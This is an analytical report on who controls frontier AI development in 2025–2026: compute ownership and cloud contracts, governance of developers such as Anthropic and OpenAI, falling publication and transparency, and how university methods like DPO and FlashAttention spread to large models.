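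Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* marks its 2026 figures, last updated on 26 November, as partial. Epoch AI usually adds the most prominent releases within days but may take months to add others, so a count of the year so far would exaggerate the share of the best-known companies. 2025 is therefore the latest year that can be compared with earlier ones.

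Developers use their power to withhold results when they set release terms. In 2025 they released 45 of the 95 notable models through an API, an online service that lets customers' programs use a model without downloading it. This was the most common type of release. They withheld the training code for 80 of the models.

### What the landlords own and what the contracts allow

The cloud companies that supply frontier developers also invest in them. Microsoft is a shareholder in OpenAI and its largest supplier, and close to half of the $34 billion of costs in OpenAI's accounts went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Amazon and Google were early investors in Anthropic and are still its largest suppliers. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion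 on Microsoft's cloud, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. In April 2026 Amazon added $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met certain milestones.

Shareholders normally get some control through votes, but the Anthropic shares held mainly by its strategic business partners carry none. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public, says these shares generally become voting shares only when a partner sells them to an unrelated buyer. The partners therefore get income and influence from their investment, but no vote on which model Anthropic trains next. A company that the seven co-founders control is to have 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees with no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the writer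 Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Contracts for compute give the partners more leverage. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts signed contracts at face value, including $730 billion from OpenAI and $672 billion from Anthropic. Other totals for Anthropic differ because they include different kinds of commitment. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases, while Mowshowitz puts all of Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

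About $442 billion of Anthropic's contracts are non-cancellable, including minimum-spending deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic has to pay whether or not it uses the chips, unless the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms.

These commitments mainly restrict the developer's freedom to leave. They probably restrict the suppliers too, because the suppliers have planned around the income. OpenAI accounts for $250 billion of Microsoft's listed contracts and for all of Oracle's, worth roughly $300 billion, which Oracle would lose if it shut OpenAI out.

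Microsoft has one right over the results of OpenAI's research, which is to run OpenAI's models in its own data centres and sell access to them. OpenAI used to receive 20% of that revenue, but has received none since the two companies renegotiated their deal in April 2026. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude, though Anthropic pays for the compute and shares the revenue with them. A developer can keep its model secret, but once it lets a cloud company sell the model, it shares some control over who may use it.

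### Renting from a competitor

As a competitor, SpaceX has reasons to want Anthropic to fail. Its lease to Anthropic runs until May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to 龙 in *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*, a Chinese news report based on The Information's reporting. Three months' rent is $3.75 billion, more than a third of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending in the third quarter, so SpaceX's decisions matter a great deal to Anthropic.

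Google, the largest owner of AI compute, also rents chips from SpaceX. From October 2026 it pays $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, probably of the Blackwell generation. That is about $11.50 an hour per chip, roughly three times the price of such chips on long contracts in August 2025. The price may cover more than the chips, but it suggests that an owner with spare capacity can set the terms for almost any customer this year.

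Anthropic is trying to depend less on the companies that rent it computing capacity. It plans to invest $50 billion in data centres in Texas and New York with the cloud start-up Fluidstack, and some of them began operating this year. It has also ordered chips of its own from Google and AMD. Still, Amazon and Google are due to supply 11 of the roughly 15 gigawatts it secured between October 2025 and September 2026, so it will rent capacity for many years.

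### Who could stop a training run

If Anthropic started a 100-day training run on SpaceX's chips, about as long as the longest runs of the early 2020s, its managers could cancel it the same day. SpaceX could end the lease, but even if it gave notice on the first day, the run would be 90% finished by the time the lease ended. Amazon and Google could not vote against the run. The trustees could replace a majority of the directors, but that would probably take longer than cancelling a run, and the founders and employees might overrule the trustees.

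A company that rents chips to a developer could break the contract and switch them off at once, but it would then face a lawsuit and lose a very large customer, and other customers would start looking for safer suppliers. The company can therefore decide how much research the developer does next year, but it has little practical say in which experiments run this week. A run on rented chips seems to be safe from the owner for about as long as the contract's notice period.

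Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI each belong to the company that owns their chips, so no lease protects them. Google decides every year how many chips go to DeepMind and how many to cloud customers, and some industry observers think its confidence in DeepMind weakened in 2026. In the one well-documented case of an owner withdrawing chips from a frontier laboratory that year, SpaceX took Colossus 1 away from its own researchers when it rented the whole site to Anthropic. The Google lease takes about another 280,000 H100e.

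The view that developers are in control holds best for OpenAI and Anthropic, which own almost none of their hardware. For the other three, the same corporation develops the models and owns the chips, and the parent company's chief executive, rather than the head of the laboratory, probably has the final say.

Each developer also controls only its own projects. By Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic will place outside evaluators inside the company but will not slow down on its own, because it wants any other limits on the pace of development to apply to the whole industry. Anthropic can cancel its own run on an idea but cannot stop OpenAI from trying the same idea. The five developers could stop a line of research only if they all agreed, and even then other developers could take it up.

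### The Chinese developers outside the five

None of the five is Chinese. Epoch AI explains in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) that it began with American developers partly because it knows that industry better. It also believes that these five had the most compute in the world in 2025 and 2026. That seems likely, because Chinese companies together had officially bought only about 1 million H100e by the end of 2025, less than OpenAI alone was using, though smuggled chips and chips rented abroad would add to that.

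Chinese developers are much harder to leave out when control is judged by model counts. Alibaba made 11 notable models in 2025, more than Anthropic or Meta, and seven other Chinese companies made another 17, led by DeepSeek with four. Chinese organisations accounted for almost a third of the year's notable models, while Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's compute. This is probably partly because compute matters less for making a notable model than this view implies, and partly because the list counts models of very different scale equally, since American models generally use more training compute than Chinese ones, as far as outsiders can estimate.

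## Do published papers still show who shapes frontier models?

For most of the 2010s, the people who designed an important AI system usually described it in a paper within months, under their own names. Microsoft's researchers did this with ResNet and Google's with BERT, so anyone who read the proceedings of the leading conferences knew roughly who was building what. Papers remain a good guide to frontier models only if the people who build those models still describe them. One way to check is to rank the same organisations by papers, compute and finished models, and see whether the same ones lead each ranking.

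### Three rankings of eight organisations

| Organisation | Rank by papers, NeurIPS 2025 | Compute used, end of 2025 (H100e) | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | 1 | no estimate | 4 |
| Google | 2 | 1.58 million (DeepMind) | 12 |
| Peking University | 3 | no estimate | 0 or 1 |
| OpenAI | 5 or lower | 1.74 million | 19 |
| Alibaba | 5 or lower | no estimate | 11 |
| Anthropic | 5 or lower | 1.19 million | 7 |
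| DeepSeek | 5 or lower | no estimate | 4 |
| Meta | 5 or lower | 1.00 million | 3 |

The paper ranks come from Praas and colleagues, who credited each institution once for every paper it appeared on. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences came fourth, so the five organisations without an exact rank could be anywhere below that. Peking University had at most one notable model, because it is not on Stanford HAI's chart of the 20 organisations with the highest number of notable models, and the last few on that chart have one each.

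Google comes second in every column. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta rank in the same order by compute and by number of notable models. SpaceXAI, the other developer with a compute estimate, used less compute than Meta but made five notable models to Meta's three. The rank correlation for these five companies is 0.9, where 1 means that the two rankings have the same order, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. The exact figure means little, because there are only five companies and Epoch AI's ranges for OpenAI and Google overlap.

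The ranking by papers fits the other two badly. Peking University is third for papers and has almost no notable models, while OpenAI leads on compute and models but is outside the top four for papers. With five paper ranks missing, nobody can calculate an exact correlation between papers and models from this table, but it is possible to work out the limits. The formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)]

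where *n* is the number of organisations and *d* is the gap between an organisation's two ranks. Among these eight, Tsinghua, Google and Peking are first, second and third for papers, and the other five fill the remaining places in some order. Tsinghua and DeepSeek made four models each, so they share a rank of 5.5 for models. If the five fall in the order that suits papers best, Σd² is 65.5 and ρ is 0.22. In the least favourable order, Σd² is 123.5 and ρ is −0.47.

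The link between papers and models is weak at best. If OpenAI and Anthropic ranked last and second-last for papers, in either order, which is plausible given how little they publish, ρ would be at most −0.18. The choice of organisations affects the result, since the two universities account for about 45 of the 65.5 points in the favourable case. A list of companies alone might show a closer match, but universities write most papers, so anyone who uses papers to find out who shapes frontier models will have to include them.

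### Developers that hardly publish

The simplest reason for the mismatch is that some important AI companies write very few papers. *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups* (Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) covers 317 AI "unicorns", private companies valued at more than $1 billion. Over half had never led a paper. Together they led about one in 1,000 AI papers in 2025. If the year's total was close to the 258,000 publications that Stanford HAI counted for 2024, that is about 260 papers, or fewer than one per company.

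But the unicorns are a poor stand-in for frontier developers. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba are publicly traded, so they fall outside the group. Many of the 317 presumably sell products built on AI and have little reason to publish research. More relevant is that OpenAI alone received nearly 40% of the group's citations.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues counted the papers that frontier developers publish. They work on the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council, an American nonprofit. They searched OpenAlex for papers from January 2020 to March 2025 with terms such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer" in the title or abstract, and kept those with an author at one of five companies or six American universities. They split the credit for each paper among its authors.

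OpenAlex held no papers from Anthropic, so an analysis that relied on it alone would miss the company's research entirely. Strauss and colleagues took Anthropic's and OpenAI's work from the companies' websites instead. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023), an earlier comparison of 25 companies' research, added 82 OpenAI works by hand because OpenAlex had so little on the company.

| Generative AI research, January 2020 to March 2025 | Citations per paper | Papers (fractional) | Citations |
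|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 278 | 64 | 17,709 |
| Meta | 196 | 64 | 12,584 |
| Anthropic | 131 | 62 | 8,127 |
| Google, including DeepMind | 72 | 969 | 69,453 |
| Microsoft | 32 | 369 | 11,973 |
| Stanford | 24 | 828 | 19,701 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 19 | 878 | 17,030 |
| All five companies | 78 | 1,527 | 119,845 |
| All six universities | 22 | 3,578 | 78,858 |

OpenAI and Anthropic each published about one paper a month by this count, even though it includes posts on their research blogs. Stanford published thirteen times as many papers as OpenAI. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic used more compute than anyone except Google, but a ranking by papers would put them at the bottom.

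Strauss and colleagues did not collect papers from Meta's website, and they say their sample probably understates companies' impact for that reason, so Meta's true figure is likely well above 64. Their headline total of 9,439 papers seems too high. Their separate totals for companies and universities, before any division of credit, add up to 8,261. The difference, 1,178, is exactly the number of papers on safety and reliability, which the headline total apparently counts twice. Neither problem changes the order of magnitude of the gap between OpenAI and Stanford.

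### The case that a few papers are enough

A defender of paper counts could argue that papers should be weighted by citations rather than counted equally. With that weighting, the companies that build frontier models again rank highest, because the rest of the field reads and uses their work. OpenAI's 64 papers have nearly as many citations as Stanford's 828, and Google has more citations than Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, the University of Washington and MIT combined.

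OpenAI's true lead is probably larger. Strauss and colleagues point out that their data omit citations to a paper by Ouyang and colleagues, written entirely by OpenAI staff, on training models to follow instructions. That paper has about 13,000 citations, and adding them would raise OpenAI's total by almost three quarters, to about 30,700, well ahead of Stanford's. Citation totals are a shaky basis for ranking organizations when one missing record can change them this much.

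Strauss and colleagues also tested whether companies get more citations only because they choose popular topics. They used a logistic regression, which estimates how likely an outcome is from a set of characteristics. Here the outcome is that a paper is among the 1% most cited, and *p* is its probability:

log[p ÷ (1 − p)] = β₀ + βₛ + γₖ + δₛₖ

In this equation, β₀ is the starting level, βₛ is the effect of the paper's topic and γₖ is the effect of coming from a company or a university. δₛₖ lets the companies' advantage vary by topic. After accounting for topic, university papers had a 1–2% chance of reaching the top 1%, while company papers had a chance of up to about 9%.

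The equation has no term for publication year, which probably exaggerates companies' citation advantage. Older papers have had more time to collect citations, and companies' papers are likely to be older on average because their output fell between 2023 and 2024. Still, the missing term is unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

The companies' lead is clearest in research on the safety and reliability of AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI have the most citations in this area, followed by Google DeepMind, and each has far more than any of the six universities. Much of the cited work is on alignment, the training that makes a model behave as its developer intends. Anthropic's and OpenAI's alignment papers helped make their research and products known, so in this area papers do show who shaped the methods others now use.

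Citations show only which published ideas other people took up. If OpenAI uses a method in its best model but never describes it, the method gets no citations. Most of the heavily cited papers also date from years when frontier developers disclosed more. Citations can therefore show that a developer shaped the field in 2022, but not what it is doing now.

### What Google DeepMind holds back

Google DeepMind publishes far more than OpenAI or Anthropic, but its managers have become stricter about which papers come out. In spring 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the laboratory had introduced tougher vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) describes rules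 that included a six-month embargo on some papers and a requirement for several approvals before publication. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that managers block some papers altogether, including those with sensitive information about Gemini models or comparisons with competitors in which Gemini does badly.

All of these accounts depend on one newspaper's interviews with unnamed people. The publication data offer some independent support, since Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's output of papers fell particularly steeply between 2023 and 2024. They suggest that DeepMind may be holding papers back for competitive reasons, and that it has also changed from a pure research laboratory into one that develops a commercial product. People who spend their time improving Gemini have less time to write papers, even if nobody stops them from publishing.

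Google still ranked second for papers at NeurIPS 2025, months after the reports about the new rules. The total is a poor test of the rules' effect because they influence which papers are published. A manager who wants to protect Gemini will block a paper on how to train it better and approve one on weather forecasting, so Google's count can stay high while its papers contain less and less about its frontier models. An embargo can also make the published papers out of date. Google made 12 notable models in 2025, about one a month, so a paper held for six months may describe a method that several newer models no longer use.

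Selection also makes it hard to learn from the topics of company papers. Universities published about 2.3 times as many generative AI papers as the companies did in Strauss and colleagues' sample. On misinformation the ratio was 53 papers to 8, and on medical uses it was 53 to 9. On hallucinations and other errors the two groups were almost level, at 28 to 24. Companies may simply not study how people use their models to mislead others. They may also study it in detail and keep the results, since they have the logs of what users do and a legal reason to be discreet. Both would leave the same gap in the literature. (The counts rely on keywords in titles and abstracts, and most are small, so only the larger differences are worth explaining.)

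Author lists also go out of date. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, won its leaders a Nobel Prize. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*, citing a Financial Times analysis of job moves, reports that by July 2026 the company had moved most of the original AlphaFold authors to other work within a year. The papers are therefore a poor guide to who works on AlphaFold at DeepMind now. The decision to move those people was a form of control over research that no paper records.

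### Company papers among the most cited

If companies are publishing less of their important work, their share of the most-cited papers should fall. This seems to be happening in Stanford HAI's list of each year's 100 most-cited AI publications. Companies produced 17 of them in 2021, 19 in 2022 and six in 2024, while their share of notable models grew.

Those numbers cover only papers whose authors all work for companies. A paper by nine Google employees and one professor goes in a separate category for joint work. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives the full breakdown for the first three years.

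| Papers in the year's top 100 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies alone | 17 | 19 | 7 |
| Companies with universities | 31 | 35 | 25 |
| Other mixed teams | 17 | 17 | 24 |
| Universities alone | 34 | 27 | 42 |
| Other | 1 | – | 2 |

The number of papers written by companies alone fell 59% between 2021 and 2023. If joint papers with universities also count as company papers, the number fell from 48 to 32, or 33%. The "other mixed teams" include combinations such as a company and a government institute, and some with no company, such as a university and a nonprofit. If all of them had a company author, the number would have fallen from 65 to 56, or 14%. Company papers fell under each definition, but the way Stanford HAI classes joint papers makes the fall look much steeper than it is.

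Google appeared on seven of the top 100 papers in 2024, down from 20 in 2022. Only six of the 2024 papers came from companies alone, so at least one of Google's must have been a joint paper with another sector.

A change in the data may also play a part. For the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI checked the list against Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar, two research search engines that include many documents not published in journals. The 2026 edition mentions only OpenAlex as its citation source. If Stanford HAI did drop the extra check, the 2024 list could be missing reports that companies posted on their own websites, which OpenAlex covers poorly. The 2024 figure of six is therefore less certain than the fall between 2022 and 2023.

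Highly cited papers may also disclose little. The 100 most cited papers for 2023 included OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which gave no parameter count. Researchers cite such a report because they use the model or compare their own with it, and they would cite it just as often if it contained no methods. When such reports are included, the list is closer to a count of notable models than to a record of shared research.

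### Technical reports that disclose less

Technical reports are now the main publications about frontier models. The best measure of how much developers disclose in these and similar documents is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT compile every year. They score each company out of 100 on how much it reveals about its main model, including its training data, risks and economic impact. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

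Part of the 18-point fall came from changes to the 2025 edition rather than from companies becoming more secretive. The researchers revised their criteria and added xAI, Midjourney, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which all scored in the bottom half. Without xAI and Midjourney, which scored 14 each, the average of the other eleven companies is about 45, and leaving out Alibaba and DeepSeek as well would raise it further.

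New entrants do not affect an individual company's score, though new criteria can. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and the French developer Mistral from 55 to 18. One reason for Meta's fall is that it published no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model. Among the six companies scored every year, Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that explains how a developer built and tested a model. A simplified six-page card followed three weeks later, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). British lawmakers objected because Google had promised at an international summit to report publicly on its models' abilities and risks. The delay was short by the standards of academic publishing, but the card cannot replace a paper on how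 Google's researchers made the model.

In 2020, developers released about as many notable models with their training code as without it. By Stanford HAI's count, only four of the 95 notable models of 2025 came with open-source training code. Training code shows how a developer combined its ideas, often in more detail than a paper does.

Commercial pressure does not force every company to be this secretive. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and described its training data well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. But the companies that disclose the most are often not the ones whose disclosures would be most useful for understanding the frontier. IBM is not one of the developers with the most compute, and it made none of the models that outsiders most want to understand.

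### Papers signed by companies and by AI models

Authorship is changing too. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, and it withdrew three the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). Most of the results came from a single prompt per problem, according to Mowshowitz. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, warned that the release could disrupt research and discourage young scholars, IBTimes UK reported in *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research* (2026).

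The release makes any count of papers by organisation unreliable. Those 722 manuscripts are eleven times OpenAI's total from January 2020 to March 2025 in Strauss and colleagues' data, and more than twice as many as Tsinghua had at ICLR 2026. A count of AI papers would probably exclude them because they are mathematics, but a count of all papers by AI companies would include them and make OpenAI appear to have become one of the world's most prolific research institutions in a day.

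Older papers, such as the one on ResNet, described how their authors built a model. The mathematics manuscripts are the output of a model, so they are evidence of what OpenAI's unreleased system can do, but hardly any evidence of how OpenAI trained it or who did the work.

OpenAI has begun to sign such papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). In early December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper signed by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a famous open question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans.

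Both practices weaken authorship data. When a company signs as a whole, nobody can trace where the staff studied or worked before, and collective signatures are one reason OpenAlex cannot assign some papers to a country. Listing a model as an author can change how credit is split between countries. If the company in the intern's example added its own model as a fourth author, fractional counting by author would raise the United States' share of the paper from two thirds to three quarters, unless the analyst credited only people. If the model's name came first, first-author counting would move the whole paper from China to the United States, although the student had done the same work.

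The preprint server arXiv has also limited each submitter to two papers a month since 1 October 2026. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) calls the limit a stopgap. Submissions had roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more thin papers. At two a month, a single submitter would need 30 years to post as many papers as OpenAI released in a day. The cap has not reduced total submissions so far, as they rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

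The cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so a large group can spread its papers among its members, while a lone researcher with three papers ready cannot. If the limit lasts, it could shift the mix of preprints slightly towards large teams, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work. Anyone tracking industry's share of preprints month by month, as Maganur and Kejriwal did, would have to treat October 2026 as a break in the series.

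### What author lists still show

Names on papers remain the best evidence of where a developer's staff came from. The Hoover Institution found that most of DeepSeek's authors had never had an affiliation outside China. It could learn this only because DeepSeek names its authors, and could not have learned it from chip counts. The finding suggests that keeping Chinese students out of American universities would not have stopped DeepSeek from finding its researchers.

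DeepSeek and Alibaba best support the view that papers still show who shapes leading models. DeepSeek describes its methods in papers with long author lists, and Alibaba's Qwen team won a best-paper award at NeurIPS 2025. For these companies, a reader can match a named group to a method and the method to a model. But both scored in the bottom half of the Transparency Index, and Stanford HAI describes both as quite opaque. A company can publish a method, and even the finished model, while hiding the training data and the tests for risk.

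Chinese developers may also have more to gain from publishing. A company with less compute and fewer foreign customers than OpenAI can use papers and free models to win users and recruits. If that is why they are open, they could stop once they catch up, just as Meta disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024. Papers would then no longer show who builds Chinese models either, and the author lists from 2024 and 2025 would be the last good record.

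For American developers, author lists are better for tracing people than projects. An analyst can take a well-known university paper and see how many of its authors now work at OpenAI or Anthropic. Affiliation data can be wrong, however, because when a paper omits an author's employer, OpenAlex may infer it from the author's most recent publications. A researcher who moves from Stanford to OpenAI and then signs a paper without an affiliation could therefore still be counted under Stanford. This error inflates university counts and is most likely for people who seldom publish, including many staff at frontier developers.

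Gaps in publication records are also informative. Someone who published five papers a year at a university and none since joining Anthropic is probably still doing research. Counting such people would give a rough idea of how much research developers keep private, and OpenReview already has the necessary career histories for many authors. The count would also include people who became managers or moved to product work, so it could give only an upper limit on the number doing unpublished research.

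## Can researchers without large compute still change the frontier?

A developer can keep its own results private and still use ideas from outside. Those who study chip ownership and those who study the research community disagree mainly about how many of the useful outside ideas come from people with few chips.

If influence in AI research depends on compute, researchers without much of it should write a shrinking share of the papers on large models and collect fewer citations, and the methods in new models should come from the companies that trained them. If influence depends on ideas, methods invented on a handful of chips should keep appearing in models trained on many thousands. Both could happen, because a field could lose most of its outsiders and still adopt the best inventions of those who stay. Paper counts help test the first prediction, and the histories of particular methods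 help test the second.

### The compute divide

In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) argued for the first prediction. They compared how much compute companies and universities use and which topics each works on. Academic-only teams had come to produce a smaller share of the research that needs the most compute, especially research on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other people adapt to particular tasks. Academics had turned to open models that companies had already trained. Besiroglu and colleagues expected universities to do less to advance the techniques behind foundation models and less to scrutinise the models.

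They said only that the compute gap coincided with this change. Other causes were at work in the same years, including the growing share of new AI PhDs who went to industry. A professor who leaves for Google lowers the academic share of the field even if the university has plenty of chips.

### How many chips a paper uses

In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with 34,828 papers that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. They searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "large language model" and found 5,889 papers on foundation models. These made up 2% of accepted papers in 2022 and 35% in 2024. They also added a little over 600 rejected or withdrawn ICLR submissions.

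They credited each paper to the institution of its senior author.

| Senior author's institution | Institutions | Papers | Papers per institution | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 611 | 4,851 | 7.93 | 16.62 |
| Company | 163 | 1,425 | 8.72 | 29.05 |

Including 239 papers from hospitals, independent researchers and others, the counts add up to 6,515, so they must include the rejected papers. Universities wrote about three quarters of the total. The average company wrote only slightly more than the average university, but the standard deviation for companies is more than three times their average, so a few of them wrote a great deal. Google and Microsoft had more papers than any university. Under this rule, the intern's paper would count as the company's if one of its employees were listed last.

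Academics still appear to be doing research on large models, and the counts suggest which parts they have enough compute for. Nearly half of the papers were about inference, 36% were about adapting a model after its main training, and only 13% were about pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Pre-training was also the only stage whose papers reported significantly more GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI.

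Hao and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, search PDFs for the number and type of chips each paper used, but only 16.5% of papers gave a number. They therefore also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers and got GPU counts for 288 of them. Human readers had found a count in only 172 of the PDFs, and GPT-4o mini in 116. Where both the paper and its author gave a number, 46% of authors reported more GPUs than the paper did and 15% reported fewer. Some of the extra GPUs were used for experiments left out of the paper.

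The median accepted paper used four GPUs, but a few very large projects raised the mean to 46. Since a new chip can do the work of several old ones, the researchers also calculated each project's computing speed in teraflops, or trillions of operations per second.

| Outcome | Link with number of GPUs | Link with teraflops |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per institution | Inconsistent | Positive, clearest for companies |
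| Citations per paper | Modest | Stronger |
| Acceptance at ICLR | Accepted papers used more on average | Accepted papers used more on average |

The study's acceptance result is its weakest. Its introduction links GPU access to higher acceptance rates at eight conferences, but the comparison covers only ICLR, the only one of the eight that publishes its rejected papers. The distributions for accepted and rejected papers there were very similar. Some conferences also try to stop reviewers from rewarding scale. The Conference on Language Modeling, for instance, reminds reviewers that most researchers have no access to large-scale compute.

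### Why the correlation is not proof

Stanford has more chips than most universities, but it also has better-known professors, whose papers are cited more. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that reputation, networks and institutional resources probably influence the relationship between compute and citations. Citations may also lead to more compute, since widely cited groups win grants and spend them on chips.

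Five in six of the sampled papers gave no GPU count, and those that did may differ from the rest. Citations are also very uneven, with a mean of 40 per paper and a median of eight, so a few highly cited papers from well-equipped teams could account for much of the correlation.

Still, some of the link between compute and citations is probably causal. A team needs many chips to train a model and give it away, and people who use the model afterwards will cite the paper. But only a minority of projects could earn citations this way, so this is weak evidence about whether the typical four-GPU paper would have done better with eight. As with company grants, it would be fairer to compare applicants who narrowly won compute with those who narrowly missed out, and public compute programmes could make that possible.

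Even that comparison would leave out the projects that never started. A doctoral student who drops an idea because it needs 500 GPUs produces no paper, rejected or accepted. Studies of publications therefore probably understate how much a lack of compute limits research.

### Direct preference optimization

Two methods from Stanford show how an idea from a university can be adopted in large models. The first applies after pre-training, when a developer teaches a model to give answers that people like. At the time, developers usually asked people to choose between pairs of answers and trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to push the main model towards answers that the reward model scored highly. This required a lot of tuning and several models in memory at once.

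Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers could skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, trains the main model on the preference pairs directly. For a question *x* with a preferred answer *w* and a rejected answer *l*, it minimises

loss = −log σ(β · [log(π(w|x) ÷ π₀(w|x)) − log(π(l|x) ÷ π₀(l|x))])

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Before training, π equals π₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket becomes log 4 and, with β set to 1, the loss falls to 0.22. Training can lower the loss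 only by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

The paper that introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters, which are small by the standards of a frontier developer. A year later, Meta reported using DPO on Llama 3 models of up to 405 billion parameters. Meta found that DPO needed less compute than the main reinforcement-learning alternative and produced models that followed instructions better. Alibaba also reported using DPO for its Qwen2 models. OpenAI has let customers adapt its models with DPO, but that doesn't show whether OpenAI uses the method itself.

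### FlashAttention

The second method makes models faster without changing their answers. Most large language models rely on attention, a step in which the model compares every token in a text with every other. A text of 8,000 tokens needs a table of 64 million comparisons. The arithmetic is quick, but moving the table between the GPU's large main memory and the small, much faster memory beside its processors is slow.

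Earlier attempts to speed up attention had mostly approximated it, which reduced accuracy. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022), by four researchers at Stanford and one at the University at Buffalo, calculates it exactly. It splits the table of attention scores into blocks that fit in the GPU's fast memory and processes them one at a time, keeping a running total, so it never writes the whole table to slow memory. In a test on GPT-2, it did about 13% more arithmetic than standard attention but moved roughly a tenth as much data and ran more than five times faster.

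The adoption of FlashAttention is well documented. In 2023 PyTorch's developers added it to their software library, which most AI researchers use. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi listed it among the features of its Falcon models. The third version, in 2024, had authors from Nvidia and Meta, so companies with a great many chips were helping to develop a university's idea.

These cases support the second prediction, though two successes cannot show how often this happens. Both came from Stanford, one of the richest universities in the world, and the two papers share an author, Stefano Ermon. It is also unclear how widely either method has been adopted, because the best evidence of use comes from developers that publish technical reports.

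This kind of influence also falls well short of control. The Stanford researchers made FlashAttention available to developers but had no say in who used it, and it probably saved the most money for the companies with the most chips.

### What outsiders can do with open-weight models

DPO would have been hard to develop without models that the researchers could download and alter. Most academic work on language models would also be hard to do without them. In Hao and colleagues' sample, Meta's Llama was the most frequently used model family, ahead of OpenAI's closed GPT models.

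With an open-weight model, a researcher can read every parameter, record what happens inside the model as it answers, retrain it on new data, compress it, or remove its safety training to see how it behaves without it. With a closed model, researchers can usually only send questions and study the answers, and the developer can change or retire the model in the middle of a project. Open weights rarely come with the training data, though, and without that data an outsider cannot trace an unwanted behavior to the text that caused it. Testing a different pre-training method still requires paying for a training run.

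Open-weight models also trail the best closed ones. Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards of Epoch AI found that the lag has averaged about four months since January 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average gap was eight points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and it had widened slightly since October 2025. The lag varies by subject, and in October 2026 Epoch AI put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind on cybersecurity in its newsletter.

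Epoch AI's comparison puts the best open models about four months behind closed ones. The median project in the survey by Hao and colleagues took 123 days, also about four months, so a team that starts with the best open model available will finish with results about a model roughly eight months behind the closed frontier. Peer review adds further delay. Epoch AI's comparison includes only closed models that the public can use, and developers' unreleased models are further ahead.

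For many questions the delay hardly matters. FlashAttention, for example, works on any model that uses attention, whatever its age. But a study of how the newest models behave as agents, or whether they deceive their evaluators, can go out of date before it is published.

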